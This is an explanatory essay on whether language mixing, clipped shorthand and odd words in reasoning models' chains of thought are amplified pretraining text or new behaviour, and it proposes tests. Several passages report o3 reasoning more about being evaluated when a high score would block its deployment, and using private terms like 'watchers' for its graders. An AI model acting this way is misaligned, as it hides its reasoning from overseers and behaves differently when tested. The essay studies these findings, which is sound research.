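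Wang, Li and colleagues found a larger effect when Chinese made up only about 1% of the training text. Without mixed documents, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on Chinese Wikipedia rose from 40.5 to 66.0. Some of that rise could come from English names in the test articles, because the model had never seen English names in Chinese text. But the model's internal representations of English and Chinese sentences with the same meaning also became less alike.

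Neither experiment measured how often the models switched languages in their output. Shao and colleagues have released their models, so someone could sample from both versions and compare the rates. If the model trained without bilingual documents still switched, the switching could come from being able to use two languages rather than from imitating mixed text.

### Language confusion in ordinary models

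Models also change language without any training to reason. Answering wholly or partly in a language the user didn't want is called language confusion. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) tested non-reasoning models from 2023 and 2024 for it in 15 languages. The table shows how often every line of a response was in the language of the prompt. The six-language average covers Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese.

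| Model | Base, six languages | Instructed, six languages | Base, Chinese | Instructed, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5% | 6.0% | 93.2% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7% | 12.1% | 90.0% | 8.0% |
| Command R | 85.9% | 99.6% | 68.1% | 98.5% |
| Command R+ | 78.4% | 99.2% | 60.9% | 97.5% |

Instruction training made the two Llama models much worse and the two Command models much better. Marchisio and colleagues attribute this to the language of the training examples. Fine-tuning the Command R base model on English examples alone lowered its score across all the test languages from 86.2% to 77.8%, while fine-tuning it with 10% of the examples in other languages raised the score to 98.3%.

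Prompting can help at least as much. The same base model reached 99.0% when the prompt included five sample questions and answers, even though none of them were in the language it had to use. Without the samples, it had often translated a question instead of answering it, so some of the apparent confusion probably came from the model doing the wrong task.

These failures mostly resemble those of the models that received a Korean question and reasoned entirely in English. Stray English words in an otherwise Chinese answer are closer to R1-Zero's mixing, and they depend strongly on temperature. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), the instructed Command R included a stray English word in 4.1% of its Chinese responses. The rate was 9.7% at temperature 0.7, and at 1.0 it was 25% according to the paper's table or 31% according to its text.

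No response was longer than 100 tokens, so a chain of thought with several thousand tokens would have had many more opportunities to switch languages. This supports the suggestion that Li and colleagues saw little mixing in R1-Zero partly because they used greedy decoding, whereas DeepSeek-AI sampled at a temperature of 1.0.

The model tended to switch languages where the next token was least certain. In 15 Chinese responses, Marchisio and colleagues found nine places where the text switched to English. The sampler chose among an average of 3.6 tokens at those places, compared with 1.6 elsewhere. Nine cases are few, but the pattern makes sense, because an English word is more likely to be sampled when no Chinese word is clearly the best.

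However, greedy decoding doesn't prevent every switch. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined Qwen3-8B on translations chosen to provoke confusion. When a token in the wrong language was a candidate, it was the most probable token 57% of the time. A token in the right language was nearly always among the top three.

They trace part of the problem to how a model scores tokens. It represents its current state and each token as vectors, lists of numbers, and gives the token this score:

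score = length of state vector × length of token vector × cosine of the angle between them

The state vector is the same for every candidate, so a token with a longer vector can score highest even if it fits the context slightly less well. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens had vectors among the longest 5%, compared with 0.14% of tokens from languages with less training data. This helps explain why a model writing Hebrew might insert a Chinese word. The researchers acknowledge that it can't explain switches between Chinese and English, because tokens in both languages tend to have long vectors.

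Language confusion is now uncommon in the answers of leading models but hasn't disappeared. On a translation test into languages with non-Latin scripts, 0.57% of GPT-5-Chat's responses wrongly contained Chinese or Japanese characters, and 0.67% wrongly contained Latin ones. The rates were 0.67% and 1.06% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 2.27% and 5.07% for Qwen3-235B-Instruct, and 0% and 0.35% for Claude Sonnet 4. Some of these models had reasoning training, so the older Llama and Command models are better evidence that confusion can arise without it.

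Text in another language in the prompt can also make a model switch languages. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) added irrelevant Hindi text to trivia questions. Llama-3.1-8B then used Hindi script in 58.2% of its responses, while four other small models did so in at most 1.2%. This makes it more plausible that the English template around R1-Zero's Chinese questions encouraged English, but the effect varies by model.

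The rate at which DeepSeek-V3-Base mixes languages when it solves problems would be the most useful number for R1-Zero, but Li and colleagues set that model's results aside. The nearest substitute is the 14.8% rate of language mixing they found for another base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on Chinese questions.

### Informal prose and self-correction

The corpus studies sort text by language rather than style, so they don't measure how much of it is informal. Some corpora must contain a lot of informal text, since social media conversations made up half of PaLM's training data. Another 5% was source code, where programmers often leave terse comments. Commit messages, which record changes to a program, are also terse, as in "fix typo, rerun tests". People working through mathematics on a forum also abandon attempts and correct themselves, which textbooks usually leave out.

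Some of this prose differs enough from standard English that a language detector mislabels it. Blevins and Zettlemoyer checked lines from a corpus of stories that their program had labelled foreign, and about a quarter were English, many of them from dialogue. The program also mislabelled this line from a collection of books: "Dere's buzzards circlin ova dem trees."

People often use the clipped grammar found in o3's early chains, such as "Better abide by" an instruction. Schoen compares the style to the notes on his phone, although private notes are less likely than forum posts to end up in a web corpus. This doesn't explain o3's vocabulary, since people who leave out subjects don't usually write "marinade" in place of an ordinary verb.

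There is more direct evidence that base models correct themselves in writing. DeepSeek-AI had presented R1-Zero's "aha moment" as emerging during reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested this by running DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 math questions with R1-Zero's template. The base model already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" in some of its responses.

R1-Zero used self-reflective language, such as "wait", more often than its base model did on the same questions, but a response that contained it wasn't necessarily more likely to be correct. The word "wait" also doesn't prove that a model has found a mistake, because the model could be copying the way people write when they find one.

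*From Emergence to Control* (2025) found the same difference in frequency with a smaller model. Qwen2.5-1.5B sometimes wrote reflections on its work, but much less often than a version fine-tuned on R1's examples. The base model's activations still differed between reflective passages and others, so it had learned something about this kind of writing even though it rarely produced it.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which investigates where reasoning models get the word "wait", cites several studies in which self-correction appeared in base models or developed during pretraining. It also cites a report of self-verification emerging through reinforcement learning in a model with about a trillion parameters, but notes that the report doesn't give the base model's rate of self-verification, which is needed to tell whether the behaviour was new or only became more frequent.

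All of this evidence concerns reflection, which is easy to count because it relies on a few recognisable words. This evidence doesn't establish how often base models drop subjects and articles while solving problems. Counting pronouns, articles and forms of "to be" in samples from DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero would give a first answer.

### Habits passed from model to model

Some of the text that models learn from before reinforcement learning was written by other models. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek-AI states that it did not intentionally add synthetic data to DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data, but that some of the web pages in it contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model could therefore have learned to write "Aha" from text by a person or by another model.

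DeepSeek-V3 is still a better baseline than most later models. It came out in December 2024, when few public web pages could have contained long chains of thought from reasoning models. Qwen had released QwQ-32B-Preview only a month earlier, and OpenAI hid o1's raw chains, so any OpenAI text in the corpus probably consisted of ordinary answers.

Later models can encounter such chains much more directly. Many developers add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning, in which the model still predicts the next token, but on a selected mixture of text. That mixture can include an earlier model's reasoning, and so can the examples for supervised fine-tuning. If a reward made an odd word common in the earlier model's reasoning, the later model can learn the word by imitation before it receives any reward.

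OpenAI has described how a reward created a verbal habit that then spread, though in answers rather than chains of thought. From GPT-5.1 onward, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces this to training for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which unintentionally gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures.

According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Its responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses. The remaining third of mentions came from other modes, because a feedback loop in training had spread the habit to them. OpenAI removed the reward that encouraged the habit and also filtered creature words out of its training data, which makes sense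 only if the data could pass the habit on.

A similar process might explain why GPT-5 shares the words "marinade", "illusions" and "overshadow" with o3. Some people who have followed these models suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-5 and its successors on o3's chains of thought, perhaps during mid-training, to save time. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the training data to confirm this. The models could also share a base model or an earlier training stage that favoured the same words.

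OpenAI may not have been able to filter the odd words out of o3's chains before reusing them. If most chains contained at least a few, removing every such chain would have left little to train on, so OpenAI would have had to let some of the words through. OpenAI could find out whether GPT-5 learned these words before its own reinforcement learning by sampling from the model just before that stage and counting how often it wrote "marinade".

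## Is the drift new behaviour or amplified pretraining text?

Mixed languages, terse notes and self-corrections occur in the trillions of tokens that base models learn from, but a base model may still never produce them in the middle of a math problem. To find out whether reinforcement learning created these patterns or made them more common, we need to know what the base model writes at the same point in a problem.

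### A test for amplification

A pattern is amplified from pretraining text if the base model, given the same problem and the same preceding text, produces it at a measurable rate and the trained model produces it more often. It is new behaviour if the base model doesn't produce it in any practical number of samples.

If a pattern is absent from n independent samples, its true rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). Li and colleagues found no switches into Chinese when the base model Qwen2.5-32B answered 500 English questions, so the base model's true switching rate could still be as high as 0.6%. QwQ-32B-Preview switched on three of the same questions, which is also 0.6%. Three responses are too few to show that the reasoning model learned something its base model couldn't do.

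Training also samples far more text than a researcher usually does. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 16 answers to each question, which makes at least 166,400 responses. A pattern that appears in one response in 10,000 would turn up about 17 times. Someone who read 500 responses from the base model would have a 95% chance of missing it, and might conclude that it first appeared during training.

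The context has to match as well, so a base model's average rate over all kinds of text would be a poor comparison. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 learned that a high score would block its deployment, and its reasoning about being evaluated increased over training. This reasoning did not increase when a low score would block deployment instead.

A behaviour that is rare early in training is not necessarily new. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that R1-Zero almost never wrote "wait" early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it much more after step 8,000. DeepSeek-AI describes this as reflection emerging at a particular point, but other researchers found "wait" in some of the base model's responses. The total count of reflective words rose five- to sevenfold, but the chains also grew from hundreds of tokens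 to thousands, so these words may not have become a larger share of the text.

The drift could also fall between the two, with the model using an old word in a new way. The base model knows the word "watchers" and can write about people who check a test, but it might never call those people "watchers". Training would then have created that use of the word.

### Scoring a chain with the base model

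Sampling from the base model is an inefficient way to find rare patterns. A researcher can instead give the base model a chain that the trained model wrote and measure the probability it assigns to each token. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* used a similar comparison and found that the tokens that training changed were always among the base model's five most likely. This finding is good evidence of amplification in ordinary reasoning, but it may not hold for strange text.

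DeepSeek has published the weights of both R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3-Base, so outsiders could make the comparison for strange text too:

1. Sample chains from R1-Zero and mark the first departure from ordinary prose in each.
2. Give DeepSeek-V3-Base the same question and the chain up to that point.
3. Record the probability that each model assigns to the odd token.
4. Have the base model continue from that point many times, and count how often it departs from ordinary prose in the same way.

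The first departure from standard prose matters most because models imitate the text already in their context. Once a chain has used "watchers" to mean graders three times, the base model may well predict a fourth use.

The third step needs both models because sampling is random. If R1-Zero gave the odd token a probability of only 0.01%, the token's appearance doesn't show that training favoured it. If R1-Zero gave it 10% and the base model 0.1%, training made it 100 times more likely. The fourth step is necessary because a switch into Chinese can start with many words. Fifty possible openings with a probability of 0.1% each add up to a 5% chance of switching.

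To test a word with a suspected private meaning, such as "watchers", the researcher would collect passages in which the trained model clearly refers to a grader, remove the word, and compare the base model's probabilities for "watchers" and for ordinary terms like "graders" in its place. Only OpenAI could run this test on o3, because it has not published the weights.

### What the count of "marinade" can show

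The best-known number in this debate is the frequency ratio of 8,344 for "marinade". If the word accounts for one in 10 million words on the web, that ratio would make it about one in 1,200 in o3's chains.

Amplification alone could produce such an increase. A word whose probability rises by 1% at each training step becomes 8,344 times as likely after about 900 steps. At an initial frequency of one in 10 million, the word would appear about 20 times in a run that sampled 100,000 chains of 2,000 words, which is often enough for the reward to act on it.

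This doesn't show that amplification is what happened, because web text is the wrong baseline. The ratio combines two comparisons:

chains / web text = (base model's reasoning / web text) × (chains / base model's reasoning)

Only the last part measures the effect of training after pretraining. The table holds the assumed web rate at one in 10 million and varies the unknown rate at which the base model writes "marinade" while solving problems.

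| Base model's rate while reasoning | Base model's reasoning compared with web text | o3's chains compared with base model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 words | 100 times | 83 times |
| 1 in 10 million words | 1 time | 8,344 times |
| 1 in 1 billion words | 0.01 times | 834,400 times |

The last row seems more realistic than the first, since people rarely mention marinades while solving physics problems. The published ratio may therefore understate how much training changed the word's frequency. But for a term such as "hidden tests", which programmers use but most web pages don't contain, a ratio calculated the same way would overstate the change.

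Even a perfect baseline would not settle what a word means in o3's chains of thought, because "marinade" might appear only in recipes in the base model's text but where a verb should be in o3's.

### The wrong DeepSeek baseline

A common argument is that reinforcement learning must have created the unreadable text, because DeepSeek-V3 writes clean prose and R1 and R1-Zero sometimes don't, even though all three come from the same base model. Jose makes this argument about R1.

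Jose almost certainly tested the instructed model, since he calls it DeepSeek-V3 and describes it as sharing a base model with R1. This is a problem because R1-Zero and R1 both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, not the instructed model.

Instruction training favours tidy text, so V3's clean output doesn't show whether the base model also wrote cleanly. The base model may have written clean text that reinforcement learning made messy in R1-Zero. Alternatively, the base model's text may already have been messy, and R1-Zero's stayed that way because it skipped the instruction training that cleaned up V3's.

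The choice of baseline reverses the result for language mixing. Li and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3-Base switched languages on 32.2% of Chinese questions, compared with 8.4% for V3 and 10.9% for R1-Zero, but they exclude the base model from their interpretation because it rambles. R1-Zero mixes languages slightly more often than V3, but about a third as often as the base model it was trained from. Length doesn't explain the base model's higher rate, because its responses were somewhat shorter than R1-Zero's.

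The base model's rambling is a serious problem, though. It averaged about 31 switches per response that had any, which suggests that some responses ran on into unrelated bilingual text. But even if two-thirds of its mixed responses switched only after the solution had ended, the remaining third would still make up 10.7% of all responses, about the same as for R1-Zero. Cutting each response off at its first final answer would give a usable figure.

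Even this rough correction isn't possible for unreadable text, because Jose's scores don't include V3-Base. Prompting V3-Base with a few worked examples to keep it on task, then scoring its outputs with the same grader, would show how much of R1-Zero's score was there before reinforcement learning.

### What reward selects from pretraining

Researchers can avoid relying on an unknown pretraining corpus by building their own. *Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained models from scratch on mixtures of mathematical text and several collections of worked solutions, each with its own format. It then trained the models with reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems.

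With every mixture, the models quickly settled on the format of one collection and mostly stopped using the others. In the main example, this happened within the first pass through the training problems, at the same time as the largest gain in accuracy. Removing the KL penalty gave similar performance.

Reinforcement learning can therefore change a model's style suddenly and almost completely using only formats from pretraining. This closely resembles Llama's change from Ukrainian to English in the experiments by Park and colleagues. It's less like R1-Zero's mixing within a response, since a model that settles on one format should usually settle on one language too. The exception would be a format that itself mixes languages, such as Chinese technical prose with English terms.

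*Select and Improve* (2026) offers an explanation for some of these increases. It took models that could already reason in two ways and trained them on a mix of "evaluation" and "inversion" problems, in proportions of 50:50, 75:25 and 90:10. Each time, the share of responses that used forward reasoning ended up close to the share of evaluation problems. The models had learned to use the approach that suited each kind of problem, so the approach for the more common kind became more common overall.

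Language mixing could increase in the same way. If English terms help with geometry and most training questions are about geometry, the overall rate will rise even though the model has no general preference for mixing. Comparing rates separately for each kind of problem would reveal this.

Neither study shows that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviour learned in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found real gains in ability under some conditions. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then trained them with GRPO. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was also correct.

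On problems in the pretraining range, the trained models were right more often on the first attempt but solved no more problems within 128 attempts, which is consistent with amplification. Training on slightly harder problems, with 11 to 14 operations, let the models solve problems that the base model had failed 128 times. They combined familiar operations into longer solutions, which resembles the middle possibility of old words in a new use.

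Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the pretraining data came from a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When that share was 0% or 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed in the second setting, even though half of the training problems used that setting. At 1%, it succeeded on problems with as many as 20 operations. The failures likely occurred because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all wrong.

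These thresholds may not apply to language mixing. The earlier estimate put true alternation between languages at about 0.14% of the pieces in PaLM's corpus, close to the 0.1% share that failed in the experiment. But that is about 1.1 billion tokens in PaLM's corpus, compared with 10 million in the artificial one. The experiment kept the size of the corpus fixed, so we can't tell from it whether the share or the number of tokens matters. It also measured the ability to solve problems, and a model may need much less exposure to pick up a way of writing.

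### Language mixing

DeepSeek-AI's account is strongest for language mixing. The base model learned Chinese and English from its pretraining corpus, which also included a great deal of mathematical and programming text in which people reason step by step. DeepSeek-AI says this lets the base model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning can then select and improve the good ones. If some of those solutions already mix languages, reinforcement learning can make mixing more common without introducing a new behaviour.

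Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3-Base both switched languages before any reinforcement learning, which is evidence that the drift is amplified pretraining text. R1-Zero's mixing of the two main languages of its corpus adds little, because a model that had invented a bilingual strategy would also have to use languages it knew.

Some of the later growth may come from longer responses. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 1,041 tokens on Chinese questions and switched languages in 14.8% of its responses, which implies roughly a 1 in 6,500 chance of a first switch at each token. If that chance stays constant, QwQ-32B, which averaged 3,420 tokens, would switch in about 41% of its responses, but it switched in 29.2%. QwQ-32B-Preview, which averaged 1,580 tokens, would switch in about 22%, but it switched in 77.4%. The token counts come from runs with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Length could therefore account for all the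 growth in QwQ-32B but only a small part of it in QwQ-32B-Preview.

Li and colleagues followed a small model through training and found that its share of mixed-language responses rose from 25% to 100%. This also fits amplification, since the model was already mixing languages at the start. However, it had learned from R1's examples, so the 25% isn't a base-model rate.

Li and colleagues argue that reasoning models mix languages strategically, and that the mixing is not just a by-product of multilingual training. People mix languages much more in speech than in writing, they note, so pretraining text contains relatively little natural mixing. They could be right that the models use mixing strategically, even though the mixing itself is not new. The best candidate for a new use is QwQ-32B-Preview's tendency to switch languages completely when it gets stuck. A researcher could test this by giving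 Qwen2.5-32B the same failed attempts and counting how often it switches too.

The drop in performance from a language-consistency reward doesn't show whether language mixing is new behaviour either. As 1a3orn notes, a model that copied a bilingual person's working word for word would also lose reward for mixing languages, and do worse if training forced it to stop.

A spelling mistake provides more specific evidence of copying. 1a3orn describes a chain that contains 也不知到, which makes no sense, instead of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The last characters, 到 and 道, are both pronounced *dào*, and people who type Chinese by pronunciation easily choose the wrong one. A language model doesn't type, so it probably learned the mistake from someone who did. This is one example, and the model could have learned it from another model's text, but the mistake is hard to explain as part of a newly invented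 language.

### Odd words and private senses

1a3orn makes a similar case for shorthand. Late in its chains, DeepSeek-V3.2 leaves out forms of "to be" and the spaces after commas, as people do in hurried notes. Imitation of such notes would also explain abbreviations like "Dg", which save no tokens.

This explanation is persuasive for clipped grammar, such as o3's "Better abide by", but less so for "marinade" or "parted of conversation", which don't look like anyone's notes. 1a3orn attributes those to faulty training and expects that a better setup would have made o3 both easier to read and more capable. Faulty training would explain why useless words survive, but not where they came from.

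The strongest evidence for new behaviour is OpenAI's finding that o3's use of words such as "watchers" and "aggregator" changed during its capability training. People also give words private meanings in their notes, but a model wouldn't learn from those notes that "aggregator" means the thing that grades it.

Before o3 started writing about alignment tests in unusual words, it may already have been able to recognise them. It came to mention such tests far more often during training, but when asked directly, it didn't get significantly better at telling test transcripts from real ones. OpenAI suggests that the training may have made o3 more likely to bring up the subject rather than better at recognising a test.

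"Aggregator" therefore looks like an old word with a new use. "Watchers" is less certain, because its normal meaning is so close to its meaning in o3's chains. Early capability training also differs from the base model, so if the base model used either word for graders even occasionally, training amplified an existing use.

1a3orn remarks that new jargon doesn't make a new language, and Schoen replies that nobody in the argument claims it does. They agree that o3's text isn't an invented language, but disagree about how far its words have moved from their ordinary meanings. 1a3orn thinks a model may give some words slightly more formal meanings. Schoen thinks this greatly understates what OpenAI found.

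### Unreadable text

A base model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, including tokens that would make no sense in context. Later training can therefore amplify a nonsensical use of a word even if the pretraining text contains no such use. For example, the model can give "Schedulers" a slight chance of appearing in the middle of a babysitting problem even if nobody has ever written it there.

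The recurrence of the same strange tokens in runs with different random seeds suggests that the starting models already preferred those tokens, which favours amplification. But the preference could come from a quirk in how the models score tokens, such as the long token vectors described earlier, rather than from pretraining text. It could also come from distillation, since the starting models were distilled from R1.

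A single stray token and a long unreadable passage also need different explanations. If each junk token had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing, a run of ten would have a 1 in 10³⁰ chance. In long passages, each strange token must therefore make the next one more likely. Base models may already behave this way, since they continue whatever text they receive. A researcher could test this by inserting one, then five, then twenty junk tokens into a base model's solution to see when the model stops returning to normal prose. If one token is enough, reinforcement learning only had to make the first junk token more common.

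Meta's Code World Model is the clearest case of amplification, since its output already contained some gibberish when reinforcement learning began. But other training stages came before that, and Meta doesn't describe the base model's output.

Some unreadable text may come from how a model is served or sampled rather than from what it learned, in which case neither explanation applies. *r1 cot illegibility revisited* suggests this for R1's garbled chains on one company's server. Jose also recalls that a low sampling temperature made illegible chains rarer, as it would if they began with improbable tokens.

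Repetition is also an old problem. When Li and colleagues generated long responses, their software had to check for loops and stop them. The looping in o3's worst passages could therefore be the same problem, with unfamiliar words in the loops. That would fit Schoen's view that safety training caused most of the loops but not the words.

### Is drift the default?

Schoen argues that word meanings drift by default when training rewards only correct answers. He compares this to human languages, which change when communities lose contact with each other. He doesn't claim that every model will end up with o3's loops, and he thinks easy remedies probably exist. He puts the burden of proof on those who expect meanings to stay the same, because he knows of no evidence that they do without intervention.

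nostalgebraist, who sees o3 as an outlier, points out that the models with more readable chains include some that are more capable than o3 or have probably had more reinforcement learning. If text like o3's were the default, another developer should have produced it by following a simple recipe and not caring about readability. R1-Zero came close to that recipe, and nostalgebraist remembers its chains as much more readable than o3's.

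Schoen could answer that other developers may have put pressure on their models' chains of thought, as he suspects Anthropic did. nostalgebraist replies that outsiders know much about only one such intervention, OpenAI's fine-tuning of o3's chains for safety, which made the text worse, and that it would be odd if every other developer's unknown intervention had worked so much better. Schoen objects that this lumps together different kinds of training, since imitating chosen chains and rewarding harmless-looking ones could have opposite effects.

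The two sides disagree less about o3 than about other models. Both accept that o3 writes strangely, and "watchers" could have gained a new sense in o3 even if such changes are rare elsewhere. They disagree about how many training runs would show drift if developers left the chains alone. Counting model families can't settle this. 1a3orn points out that GPT-5 and its successors probably inherited their vocabulary from o3, so they aren't separate cases. The readable models may not be independent evidence either, because they may have learned from one another's text or from chains that people had edited.

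Repeated training runs from one base model would give a better answer. A developer could train five copies with different random seeds, reward only correct answers, hide the chains from every grader, and track the meanings of a few dozen words. If the same words changed in the same way in every run, the base model probably already had a tendency towards those changes. If different words changed in each run, that would support Schoen's idea of drift. If meanings stayed stable in most runs, o3 would look more like the accident that nostalgebraist describes.
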